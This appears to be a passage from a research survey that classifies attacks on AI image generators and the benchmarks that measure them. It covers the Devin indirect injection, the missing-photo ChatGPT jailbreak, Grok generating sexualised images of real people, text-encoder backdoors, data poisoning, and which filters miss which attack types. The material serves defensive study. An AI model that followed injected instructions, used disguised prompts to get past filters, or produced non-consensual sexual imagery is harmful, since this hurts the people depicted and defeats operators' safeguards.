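Chang and colleagues' fragmentation dimension for indirect injection counts the pieces the attacker supplies, not the steps the system takes. In their example, the attacker split the instructions for the coding agent Devin across two web pages. The first page contained instructions to make Devin's files available on a local server and visit the second page, which contained instructions to open that server to the internet.

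They compare this with "mosaic prompts", in which a user obtains harmless-looking pieces in separate conversations and assembles them elsewhere. The two attacks differ in where the attacker puts the pieces and who combines them. Attacks on image systems differ from one another in the same two ways.

| Attack | What the attacker splits | Who or what combines the parts | Does one output break the rules? |
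|---|---|---|---|
| Picture and caption | The content of one picture | The viewer | Yes, if a check reads both together |
| Chain of edits | The request, over several turns | The editor | Yes, the final picture |
| Text and second picture | The request, between two inputs | The editor | Yes, the edited picture |
| Picture story | The content, over several pictures | The viewer | No |
| Mosaic prompt | The request, over separate conversations | The attacker | No |
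| Fragmented indirect injection | The instruction, over several sources | The agent | It depends on the attacker's aim |

Fragmentation covers only some of these rows. A caption attack can arrive in a single prompt that states everything openly, so it isn't fragmented in the sense that Chang and colleagues intend. The attacker has instead divided the meaning of the result. A classification needs a broader term, such as composition, to cover attacks that divide either the request or the meaning of the result.

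The picture stories are the best argument for making composition its own category. The user doesn't need to disguise any words, claim any authority or alter any pixels, so a classification without composition can describe little of how such an attack works. Composition also meets Chang and colleagues' two conditions for a dimension, because no other label expresses it fully and it changes what a defence has to observe.

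But those are conditions for a dimension, which can apply to any attack. An attacker can split a jailbreak or an injection, and each piece can be typed, drawn or disguised with a euphemism. If composition were a separate category, researchers would have to choose between "composition" and "obfuscation" for a chain of edits that used both. Chatbot attacks can also be composite, and Giarrusso and colleagues classify requests broken into parts under "cognitive overload".

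Whether an attack is composite also depends on how much the safeguard examines at once. If a monitor reads the whole session, the prompts for a hateful story may amount to a fairly plain request for one. It is therefore better to treat composition as an attribute and record what the attacker split and who combines the parts. A simple yes or no would group a chain of edits, which a good output filter could stop, with a picture story, which would get past a filter that checks each picture separately.

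Even a monitor that reads the whole session can miss an attack that uses more than one service. Sun and colleagues note that earlier work on multi-turn attacks mostly assumed one service with one conversation history, while their hidden logo passes from one company's generator to another's editor. Wang, Gao and colleagues describe a study by Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt in which a well-protected commercial model made a harmless picture and an unprotected local model then edited it into a harmful one. The commercial service had nothing to block, because its rules allowed both the request and the picture.

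## Is every unsafe image the result of an attack?

The attacker in the study by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt wants a harmful picture. But people also get unsafe pictures they never asked for, and services sometimes return harmful pictures because nothing blocks them. On the balloon service, a red balloon could appear because the generator added one by mistake, or because the operator never added the rule to the filters. Somebody may also have tampered with the model before the service installed it. Anyone who runs the same model at home without a filter can generate red balloons freely.

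Anyone classifying attacks has to decide which of these cases to include. It helps to know who wanted each image, which rule it broke and who could have prevented it.

### A photo that was never attached

In spring 2026, people on X shared a prompt asking ChatGPT to restore an attached photo, although they had attached none. Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carried a BBC report, says the prompt began as a joke. ChatGPT invented a picture, and according to Android Authority the results were often scary. Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, examined the prompt in early May and wrote about it in *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*. The Indian Express reports that Mindgard said even the original wording produced many highly sexualised images.

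The company's researchers then changed a word or two. Mindgard says the altered request named no subject and only claimed that the guardrails were off and ChatGPT could generate without restriction. This version produced scenes of extreme violence, some of it sexual. Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026) reports instead that the researchers persuaded ChatGPT that the missing picture was extremely graphic. If that is right, the altered request hinted at what to draw.

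If someone forgets to attach a photo and gets a sexualised picture, the system has malfunctioned, but no one has attacked it. The altered request is a jailbreak because the researchers were trying to get past the safeguards. The false claim about the guardrails may also have been a direct prompt injection if ChatGPT's system prompt contained rules about images.

OpenAI's content rules apply to both the original request and the altered one. IBTimes UK reports that ChatGPT should not generate erotica or extreme gore except in contexts such as science, history, news or art. The altered request clearly led to a breach. Whether the original did too depends on how explicit the pictures were.

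OpenAI told the press that part of the problem was prompts that mention an image the user hasn't attached. According to The Indian Express, the company was working on having ChatGPT ask for the missing file. This is a reasonable explanation of why ChatGPT made up an image, since a request to restore a missing photo contains almost no information about what to draw. It doesn't explain why so many of the invented images were sexual or violent, or why no later check withheld them.

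OpenAI also said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Mindgard found that small variations still worked and guessed, from outside the company, that OpenAI had only added a simple classifier. Its researchers used the same technique to get sexual and violent pictures from Grok, the chatbot built into X. When Axios tried it for *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused, and Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Mindgard doesn't say how many attempts it made, so Grok's safeguards could fail often or rarely.

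Once the original request had gone viral, many of the people who typed it knew what it might produce. The same request can therefore be an accident by someone who forgot the attachment or a deliberate exploit by someone hoping for a disturbing picture, and the service would have little way to tell which.

### Prompts that nobody wrote as attacks

Researchers had measured unsafe results from ordinary-looking prompts long before this. In 2022, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues published I2P ("inappropriate image prompts") alongside Safe Latent Diffusion. I2P contains 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, on seven subjects including violence, self-harm and sexual content. Few of the prompts use openly offensive language, but when the researchers generated ten pictures from each with Stable Diffusion, automated classifiers judged about 39% of them inappropriate.

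That rate doesn't apply to everyday prompts, because Schramowski and colleagues searched a public gallery for words connected with the seven subjects, which selected prompts that were likely to produce unsafe images. They also couldn't know what each writer had wanted. Some were probably shocked by the images they got, while others may have avoided explicit words on purpose.

I2P concerns a model from 2022, but researchers kept using its prompts to test both concept removal and attacks. UnlearnDiffAtk, for example, adds computed changes to I2P prompts. Some of those prompts already produce the forbidden picture unchanged, so they shouldn't count as successes for the attack. The UnlearnDiffAtk paper therefore reports separately how many prompts worked without changes.

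### What Grok allowed

A service can produce unsafe images without being attacked if it does what users ask. On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI, the maker of Grok, introduced a button on X for editing pictures, including those of other people. Users were soon getting sexualised images of real people, some of them children. The fullest official account is the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). It cites an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, of about 3 million such images between 29 December and 8 January. The commissioner took no position on the number.

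xAI's acceptable use policy prohibited sexualising children and depicting people "in a pornographic manner". The terms did not seem to forbid sexualised pictures of adults who had consented, and neither company had a way to check for consent. xAI told the commissioner that it already filtered both requests and results, partly by keyword. Vergnolle (2026) argues in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built". That claim goes further than the Canadian findings, although xAI is the only source for what its filters did.

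X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" who, they said, got around the safeguards with innocent-sounding words, which would be a jailbreak by disguised wording. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada recorded this explanation but concluded from the scale of the problem that the safeguards were insufficient. It also noted that xAI had earlier rated the periodic generation of such images as a "low" risk. It did not report what share of requests used disguised words.

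Tests by Reuters suggest that many requests needed no disguise. After X announced restrictions in January 2026, Reuters reporters ran two batches of prompts, and in the second, Grok produced sexualised images in 29 of 43 cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama declined all the identical or near-identical prompts that the reporters tried on them. *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that Grok complied even when users said outright that the person had not consented, which someone trying to fool a filter would be unlikely to mention.

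But the reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so xAI's ban on pornographic depictions may not have covered some of the pictures they got. If so, no rule barred Grok from making those pictures.

The Grok episode seems to have mixed several situations. Suppose the operator of the balloon service bans red balloons in its terms of use but has no filter for them. A user who asks for one breaks the terms but doesn't get past any safeguard. If the operator has a filter and it misses a plain request, the user gets a picture that the filter was meant to block. That counts as a jailbreak, though a very easy one, if the word refers only to the goal. A user who disguises the request is carrying out a jailbreak in the usual sense. If the operator has neither a rule nor a filter, a user who gets a picture has not attacked the service, even if the picture is harmful.

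The companies argued that users bear primary responsibility for what they generate. The commissioner rejected this because the companies had built the tool, hosted it and offered it commercially. They could also change it. On 8 January, xAI blocked requests for sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people through the Grok account on X, and six days later extended the block to the other versions of Grok. The nonprofit AI Forensics found people in minimal clothing in over half of a sample of Grok's pictures from late December, but in about 10% by mid-January. The block may not explain the whole fall, since X also limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers on 8 January.

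### When the missing safeguard breaks the law

The rule can depend on where the user is. According to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*, X announced on 14 January that it would block users from generating such images in places where they are illegal. The same request could then be permitted in one country and be an attempt to get past a safeguard in another.

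It can also depend on the date and on which company is responsible. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, said that creating or requesting an intimate image of someone without their consent would become unlawful in the UK on 6 February. Ofcom could investigate how X handled images shared on its network, but had no power to investigate how the standalone Grok service created illegal images. In October, Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open, with no finding on whether X had broken the law on illegal content. Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026) reported that Virginia and Oregon filed their own lawsuits in November.

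The European Union has gone further by making it a breach to leave out some safeguards, even if no one mounts a clever attack. Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) describes a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without consent, or sexual images of children. It covers systems that companies sell for that purpose and systems they put on the market "without reasonable safety measures". The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*.

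### Models altered before use

When someone has altered a model in advance, an innocent request can also produce an unsafe picture, but this time somebody intended it. A backdoor stays hidden until the prompt contains a chosen trigger. If M is the original model and M′ the altered one, the attacker wants

M′(x) ≈ M(x) for an ordinary prompt x, but M′(x + t) ≈ y

where t is the trigger and y is the picture the attacker has chosen. Someone who tests M′ with ordinary prompts will see nothing wrong. On the balloon service, every request for a blue balloon might work properly until a prompt contains one odd character, and then the balloon comes out red.

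Lukas Struppek, Dominik Hintersdorf and Kristian Kersting demonstrated this in *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022). They altered only Stable Diffusion's text encoder, so that a single unusual character in the prompt could add a chosen attribute to the picture or replace the user's description with a hidden one. The character could be a letter from another alphabet that looks like a Latin one, so a user who copied a prompt from the web might not notice it.

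Data poisoning, which works through the training data, can plant a backdoor or change how the model behaves for all users. The main examples differ in what triggers them, what behaviour they plant and who the victim is.

| Study | Trigger | Planted behaviour | Victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022) | One unusual character | A chosen attribute, or a different picture | A user whose prompt contains the character |
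| *Nightshade* (2023) | An ordinary word, such as "dog" | A picture of something else, such as a cat | The developer who trained on the pictures, and its users |
| *Silent Branding Attack* (2025) | None | A chosen logo in the pictures | Users of the model |

The altered generator that Sun and colleagues used to plant faint logos also needs no trigger word, but the logo becomes visible only when the user edits the picture elsewhere.

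All of these are attacks in the technical sense, but not all of them are malicious. Shawn Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade for artists whose pictures AI companies collect without permission. Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one concept in SDXL. An artist who publishes such pictures may have broken no rule, and a developer can avoid the problem by not collecting them. Struppek and colleagues pointed out that their method could also make a text encoder ignore words for nudity or violence. An operator who did that would be using a backdoor technique as a safeguard.

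A backdoor can also be part of a jailbreak, as when the person who planted the trigger later types it into somebody else's service to get a forbidden picture. If an unsuspecting user types the trigger, that user is a victim, and the incident may look like a malfunction to the operator. The user can do little about it, but whoever distributes or installs the model is better placed to check where it and its training pictures came from. An output filter may still catch a forbidden picture, but it would not normally block a logo inserted by the backdoor.

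### Filters that the user removes

Someone who runs their own copy of Stable Diffusion without its image filter uses the same generator, but nothing checks the finished picture. This differs from a jailbreak, in which a safeguard is running but wrongly allows a forbidden request.

The person running the model intends the result, but it is less clear whether they are breaking a rule. Making a picture of a red balloon at home breaks no rule, even though a commercial service might forbid it. Other pictures are illegal wherever someone makes them, and the licence for the first Stable Diffusion also prohibited some uses, such as spreading false information to harm others. In those cases the offence is making the picture or using it in a prohibited way, whether or not the model ever had a filter.

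A developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, so most of its influence comes before release. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in late 2022, Stability AI removed many sexual pictures from the training data. Users can't undo that by deleting a filter, but they can train the model further on their own pictures. Technically, this can be the same operation as poisoning, except that the person who alters the model knows about the change and wants it. European regulators may also have to decide whether a model that depends on a removable filter has "reasonable safety measures".

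Removing the filter can still be a step in an attack on someone else. An attacker can use an unfiltered copy as a surrogate to prepare a prompt for a commercial service. Someone might also remove the filter and give the model to others as if it were intact.

### One list of failures or a narrower list of attacks?

| Case | Who wanted the result | Rule broken | Who could prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
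| Missing photo, original request | Often nobody | The service's content rules, if the picture was explicit enough | The service |
| Missing photo, altered request | The person typing | The content rules and the ban on bypassing safeguards | The service |
| Plain request that no safeguard covers | The person typing | Possibly the law or the terms of use | The service, or lawmakers |
| Backdoor set off by accident | Whoever altered the model | Often the content rules, but not by the user's choice | Whoever distributes or installs the model |
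| Filter removed from an open model | The person running it | Possibly the law or the licence | The developer, in part, before release |

There is a good case for putting all unsafe images in one taxonomy, whether or not an attack produced them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does roughly this in its register of AI incidents and hazards. The register has entries on both Grok, *Canadian Watchdog Finds X's Grok AI Tool Violated Privacy Laws* (2026), and the Johns Hopkins research that produced SneakyPrompt, *Researchers Bypass AI Image Generator Safeguards to Create NSFW Content* (2023). Someone whose likeness appears in a sexualised picture suffers the same harm whether the user found a prompt that got past the safeguards or just asked. A list of attacks alone would cover only part of what happened with Grok. It would also give companies a reason to blame adversaries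 for weak safeguards, since that moves attention from their own decisions to their users.

The case for a narrower taxonomy is that only attackers adapt to safeguards. If ChatGPT always asked for the missing photo, people who had forgotten it would stop getting disturbing pictures, but someone determined to get them would try different words. Attack success rates also mean little where there is no safeguard to defeat, as with the unfiltered editors on IESBench. A broad taxonomy can also lead researchers to ask about attackers where there are none, as Wei and colleagues did with hallucinations in their survey.

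The two can coexist if attacks are one cause in a wider list of failures that also includes malfunctions and missing rules. The list would allow "unknown" for cases like the viral request, where the words don't make clear what the user wanted. A failure would still count as an attack only if someone tried to make the system act against the wishes of its operator or its user.

The difficult part of that definition is establishing what the operator wanted. X and xAI told the Canadian commissioner that they had never intended Grok to produce sexualised deepfakes. If a company's later statement were enough, any embarrassing image would count as the result of an attack. The rules and safeguards in force at the time of the request are better evidence of what the operator had decided to refuse.

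## What difference does the classification make to testing and defence?

A classification could show researchers which kinds of attack a service handles badly and which safeguard needs work. This requires comparing success rates, but rates from different studies usually can't be compared because they define success differently. Some studies count a success when a prompt gets past a filter, whatever the picture shows. Others require a forbidden picture, and others generate several pictures and require only one to be forbidden.

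The rule for judging success can change the result enormously, even when the pictures are the same. In *RISE*, Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an older attack called FGPI and tried 75 of its prompts on an open generator. A judge like those in earlier studies counted 55 of the prompts (73.3%) as successes, while a stricter judge counted five (6.7%) from the same pictures. The stricter judge counted 2.9% of the individual pictures as successes.

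The number of pictures per prompt matters too. Suppose each picture has a 5% chance of being forbidden, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of k pictures is forbidden is then

1 − 0.95ᵏ

which is 5% for one picture, 14.3% for three and 18.5% for four. Two testers could send the balloon service identical prompts and report failure rates of 5% and 18.5%, only because one of them asked for four pictures each time.

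In practice, pictures from the same prompt aren't independent, so this formula can't convert one study's rate into another's. In the low-effort study by Mustafa and colleagues, material substitution succeeded about 52% of the time with one picture per prompt. The formula predicts about 95% with four pictures, but the measured rate was 71.5%, evidently because some prompts work nearly every time and others hardly ever.

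Counting refusals can reverse a safety ranking. *A Safety Report* gives Nano Banana Pro a "worst-case safe rate" of 54.00% under two jailbreak attacks, compared with 19.67% for Seedream 4.5. Seedream refused more often, but when its filters failed, it produced much more harmful pictures than Nano Banana Pro did.

### What White Circle measured

Kharlapenko, who works for the AI security company White Circle, has warned that safety tests of image generators have no agreed minimum standards for measuring flaws like these, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). The RISE preprint (September 2026) is partly an attempt to measure such flaws more carefully.

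RISE is an automated attack that uses only typed prompts. A language model writes general strategies, then prompts that follow them. The image service generates three images for each prompt, and a judge scores the results. The program keeps and varies the strategies that score well, and uses the best five in a second round. In the terms of the earlier surveys, RISE is a black-box jailbreak that learns from the system's outputs.

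The main tests looked for nudity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored each picture from 0 to 1 against a written definition, and a score of 0.7 or more flagged the picture. Members of the research team then checked whether flagged pictures were explicit. A prompt counted as successful if at least one of its three pictures was flagged and confirmed as explicit.

The team chose this procedure after comparing several judges with human labels. On pictures from DALL·E 3, NudeNet, a detector common in earlier studies, found only 8% of the explicit ones. InternVL2 found 79%, but only 35% of the pictures it flagged were explicit. Gemini found 70%, and 67% of the pictures it flagged were explicit. Gemini alone would have given a success rate of 24.4% on DALL·E 3, but human review reduced it to 13.3%. The reviewers could not correct Gemini's misses, since an explicit picture it failed to flag would not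 have counted.

The preprint covers DALL·E 3, Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2. OpenAI launched Images 2.5 on 8 September, according to Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), and Google also released a newer model. Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* reports that White Circle tested both companies' newer systems after the original study. The figures for those systems come from the news site EURweb, which credits another outlet, Startup Fortune.

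| Image model | Prompts that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 13.3% | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
| Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% | EURweb |
| GPT Image 2 | 3.3% | Kharlapenko and colleagues |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | 7.8% | EURweb |

The method got nude pictures from the older DALL·E 3 in 13% of cases, a figure that Infobae's headline wrongly attributes to ChatGPT. This is the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit picture out of three. The share of pictures that were explicit would be 4.4% if each successful prompt produced exactly one, and 13.3% if each produced three.

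Both newer models did worse than their predecessors, and the study doesn't show why. White Circle suggested to the press that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that companies may have put capability ahead of security. There is no evidence yet for either explanation. OpenAI says Images 2.5 has the same basic safeguards as Images 2.0, with some added, so having fewer safeguards doesn't explain its worse result.

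Part of the difference could also be luck. The preprint gives no margins of error for these rates. The second round allowed 1,500 pictures per model, enough for about 500 prompts. If those prompts were independent, a measured rate of 3.3% would be consistent with a true rate between about 2% and 5%. The real uncertainty is larger, because prompts from one strategy resemble each other and one search may find better strategies than the next.

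Explaining the rise requires knowing which safeguard let each picture through and what kind of prompt got past it, but the success rate combines every failure into one number. Kharlapenko and colleagues also, sensibly, withhold their strategies and prompts. Publishing only the class of each successful prompt, such as disguised wording or artistic framing, would give operators useful information and help attackers much less.

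White Circle's 7.8% is compatible with OpenAI's own figure of 1.09% for forbidden pictures that reached the user from one of its Images 2.5 models, because the tests differed. OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts on many subjects, while White Circle looked for nudity, adapted its prompts to the results and allowed three pictures per prompt. An operator needs both kinds of test, since a fixed set of prompts can show whether an update broke something and adapting the prompts comes closer to what a persistent attacker would do.

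The subject of the requested image matters as much as the attack method. Against GPT Image 2, the estimated success rate was 3.3% for nudity and 31.0% for hateful images. The second figure is rougher because the researchers multiplied the success rate based on Gemini's flags by the share of those flags that one person judged correct in a small sample.

Kharlapenko and colleagues also tested three older attacks: SneakyPrompt, MACPrompt and the look-alike attack of Huang and colleagues. These succeeded with 92% to 100% of prompts on older open models, but none produced an explicit picture on DALL·E 3. The zeros may slightly understate how well the older attacks work, because the researchers had to replace the original language model in two of the three and were promoting an attack of their own. The results are still strong evidence that a high success rate on an old open model is a poor guide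 to success on a commercial service.

### Which filter fails against which attack

RISE treats a service's safeguards as one obstacle. To learn whether different attacks defeat different safeguards, researchers have to switch the safeguards on one at a time, which they can do with an open model. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this with eight open models, nine defences inside a model, five filters and five attack strategies.

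Their benchmark contains about 6,400 prompts (the paper gives three slightly different totals). It has six main risk categories: pornography, violence, disturbing content, illegal activities, copyright infringement and political sensitivity. The researchers divide these into 14 finer ones, splitting copyright, for example, into logos and cartoon characters. The categories come from the usage policies of image services and large technology companies. They describe what a picture shows, not how the user obtained it.

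The model generated two images for each prompt, and the prompt counted as successful if a detector flagged either image. The detector received a description of the exact elements to look for and was right 91.8% of the time.

Without filters, the average success rate ranged from 77.4% for PixArt to 92.3% for Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers conclude that more capable models tend to be riskier because they follow instructions better, which would fit White Circle's first explanation. However, they had kept only prompts that produced the intended content on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, which favours high rates on those two models. HiDream wasn't used in the selection and still reached 90.3%, so the selection doesn't fully explain the pattern.

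The filter tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. The table gives the share of prompts that still produced a forbidden picture without an attack, and the attacks that did best against each filter.

| Filter | Success without an attack | Attacks that did best against it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.0% | Not applicable |
| Word list | 11.9% | Meaningless strings, especially from MMA-Diffusion |
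| Text classifier | 24.7% | Fluent prompts by a language model, especially metaphors |
| Image classifier for sexual content | 66.2% | All five attacks raised the rate |
| Q16, another image classifier | 51.0% | All five attacks raised the rate |
| All four together | 8.9% | Some attacks still succeeded |

The first two filters are the best evidence that classifying attacks by wording has practical value. MMA-Diffusion's meaningless strings aren't on any word list, but the text classifier works from an encoding of the prompt, where the strings still resemble the forbidden words. MMA-Diffusion did worse against this classifier than any other attack. Metaphors were strong against the text classifier rather than the word list. An operator who saw many successful attacks of one kind would know which of the two filters to improve, which they couldn't learn from the overall success rate alone.

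The comparison between text and image filters is less reliable. The researchers conclude that forbidden requests are easier to recognise in a prompt than in a picture, but they built the word list from the benchmark's own prompts, including the name of every politician, logo or character in them, so it would do worse on other prompts. For the text classifier, the paper gives an average of 17.0%, but its 14 results average 24.7%, the figure in the table above. All these rates cover only forbidden prompts, so a filter that blocked every request would score 0%, the best possible score.

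Filters also worked better on some subjects than on others. The text classifier let through 1.3% of the prompts for explicit sexual content and 62.7% of those for logos. The image classifier for sexual content stopped most sexual pictures but almost no pictures of weapons.

The nine defences inside the model varied in the same way. TRCE cut the success rate for pornography from 97.6% to 3.2%, but for illegal activities only from 73.7% to 40.1%. MACE cut the rate for violence from 74.2% to 1.1% but made the pictures considerably worse. With SPEED, which edits the model's parameters, forbidden pictures of copyrighted characters were slightly more common than with no defence. The researchers tested these defences with plain prompts and ran the attacks against filters instead, so the results show which internal defences fail on which subjects, but not which attacks would defeat them.

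### A large benchmark can have narrow coverage

Fourteen categories, five attacks and five filters make 350 combinations, but in every one the generator receives only a single prompt typed by the user. No test includes an input image, an earlier turn of conversation or material from a third party.

A version of the balloon service could therefore pass all 350 tests and still act on an arrow drawn on a photograph, tell a story about a red balloon across several permitted pictures, or follow an instruction hidden on the website of a village fair. Testing a wider range of subjects doesn't help with this. *FVH-Bench* (2026) improves coverage of content by going beyond overtly harmful pictures, but the route by which a request arrives needs to be tested separately.

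The omitted attack routes matter more now that the products have changed. According to OpenAI, thinking mode in Images 2.0 can generate several pictures from one prompt. A single request could therefore now produce a whole picture story.

Research on text agents shows that varying the class of attack can reveal weaknesses that an existing benchmark misses. Chang and colleagues took 40 cases from an established benchmark, AgentDojo, in which an agent handles a user's tasks and reads material containing an injection. A recent model resisted all 40 without any added defence. They then had a language model rewrite each case so that the injection was conditional, related to the user's topic and aimed only at the content of an action. The same model failed on seven of the 40 rewritten cases (17.5%), though the sample is too small to give a precise failure rate.

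Adding more attacks of the same type wouldn't have found these failures. LLMail-Inject, one of the benchmarks Chang and colleagues examined, has 208,095 different attack samples built around only four scenarios. Checking every combination of their nine dimensions would take 512 kinds of test, so they suggest starting with the 144 pairs of values. They also name the medium that carries an injection, such as text or an image, as a possible additional dimension.

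Testers of image generators could send prompts they already have by several routes. For example, they could type a request for a red balloon, draw it on a photograph, divide it between two turns, and put it on a web page that the system reads. Because the request stays the same, any difference in the results would come from the route. IESBench compared typed and drawn versions of the same requests, and some safeguards worked much better on one version than on the other.

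The web page attack would need a different measure of success from the other three. When the user asks for the balloon, the tester needs only the operator's rule and the finished picture. When the request comes from a web page, the tester also needs to know what the user wanted, because an injection can succeed with a picture that breaks no rule. A defence must also let the user's task continue. In tests by Chang and colleagues, two defences each let 7.5% of the new attacks succeed, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks with one and 40% with the other.

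### Which safeguard could observe each attack?

An operator choosing defences needs to know where an attack can be detected. For each of the main kinds of attack, the table lists safeguards that receive enough information to detect it and checks that would probably miss it.

| Attack | Safeguard that could observe it | Check that would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling or meaningless string | Prompt filter that judges meaning; output filter | Word list |
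| Fluent rewording or look-alike | Output filter | Word list, and often a filter that judges meaning |
| Direct injection against the operator's rule | Separate model that applies the rule; output filter if the picture is forbidden | The model that the injection misled |
| Indirect injection | Check on third-party material; comparison of the result with the user's request | Filter on the user's typed text |
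| Visual instruction from the user | Model that reads the picture and prompt together; output filter | Filter on typed text |
| Perturbation aimed at the output filter | A different output filter; prompt filter if the request is plain | The filter under attack |
| Perturbation aimed at the generator's encoder | Check on the input picture; output filter | Prompt filter |
| Chain of edits | Output filter on the last picture; monitor that reads the session | Prompt filter that reads one turn |
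| Picture story | Monitor that reads the session | Output filter that sees one picture at a time |
| Hidden logo | Check on the input picture; comparison of the result with the request | Filter for forbidden content |
| Backdoor | Check on the model before use; output filter if the picture is forbidden | Prompt filter |

Researchers have tested parts of this table, including the first two rows (in T2I-RiskyPrompt) and the session monitor for picture stories. Other matches are inferred from how the attacks work. A safeguard that can observe an attack may still fail to stop it. The defence tested on IESBench read the picture and prompt together but let through two thirds of the drawn requests.

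Output filters appear in most rows of the table, and a perfect one would withhold any single forbidden picture. For attacks that end in such a picture, the class mainly helps an operator find out why earlier checks failed. The class matters more for picture stories and hidden logos, where no single picture is forbidden, and for attacks on the output filter itself.

Real output filters make mistakes. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* describes a set of 36,000 synthetic pictures that put sexual content in varied contexts. Classifiers, including GPT-4o and Gemini, got between 4.1% and 36% of them wrong. On the balloon service, the equivalent might be a filter that recognises a red balloon against a white wall but misses one among red lanterns. Earlier checks are therefore still worth having, and an operator needs to know which attacks each one can detect.

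### Do people agree on the labels?

Matching attacks with safeguards only works if different people give an attack the same label. The studies offer more evidence about labels for pictures than about labels for attacks.

Annotators in the RISE study sorted pictures into no or weak violation, borderline, and explicit violation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was between 0.46 and 0.57 for nudity and lower for the other subjects, with only 0.24 for hateful pictures. These figures measure whether people agreed that a picture broke the rules and how badly, not whether they could tell a look-alike from a metaphor.

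Even subject labels overlap. About a sixth of the prompts in T2I-RiskyPrompt have more than one label, and 558 are labelled both bloody and terrifying. GPT-4o proposed the labels and people checked them. This is a weaker test than having two people label the prompts separately, because a reviewer may accept a label they would not have chosen.

For attack labels, the closest evidence comes from prompt injections in text. In PIAtlas, one of the two researchers agreed closely with a language model's labels. Chang and colleagues compared automated labels with human reference labels on 1,049 cases. The two sets matched completely on whether an attack came in several pieces and whether it needed decoding, since fixed rules settle both questions. They matched less well on whether an injection was related to the user's topic. For example, the researchers had to decide whether booking a flight and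 booking a hotel were the same topic, and they treated them as different.

Neither comparison shows how often two people working separately would choose the same class, and neither covers attacks on image generators. The surveys of those attacks label MMA-Diffusion in several ways even when they describe the same method, which gives some reason to doubt that people would agree.

This kind of disagreement could change a test's conclusion. Suppose a tester tries 100 prompts on the balloon service and labels 50 as artistic framing and 50 as obfuscation. If 30 of the first group and 20 of the second produce a red balloon, artistic framing looks like the more serious problem, with a success rate of 60% against 40%. A second tester, looking at the same prompts and pictures, might label ten of the successful artistic prompts as obfuscation. Artistic framing would then have 20 successes in 40 prompts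 and obfuscation 30 in 60, so both rates would be 50%.
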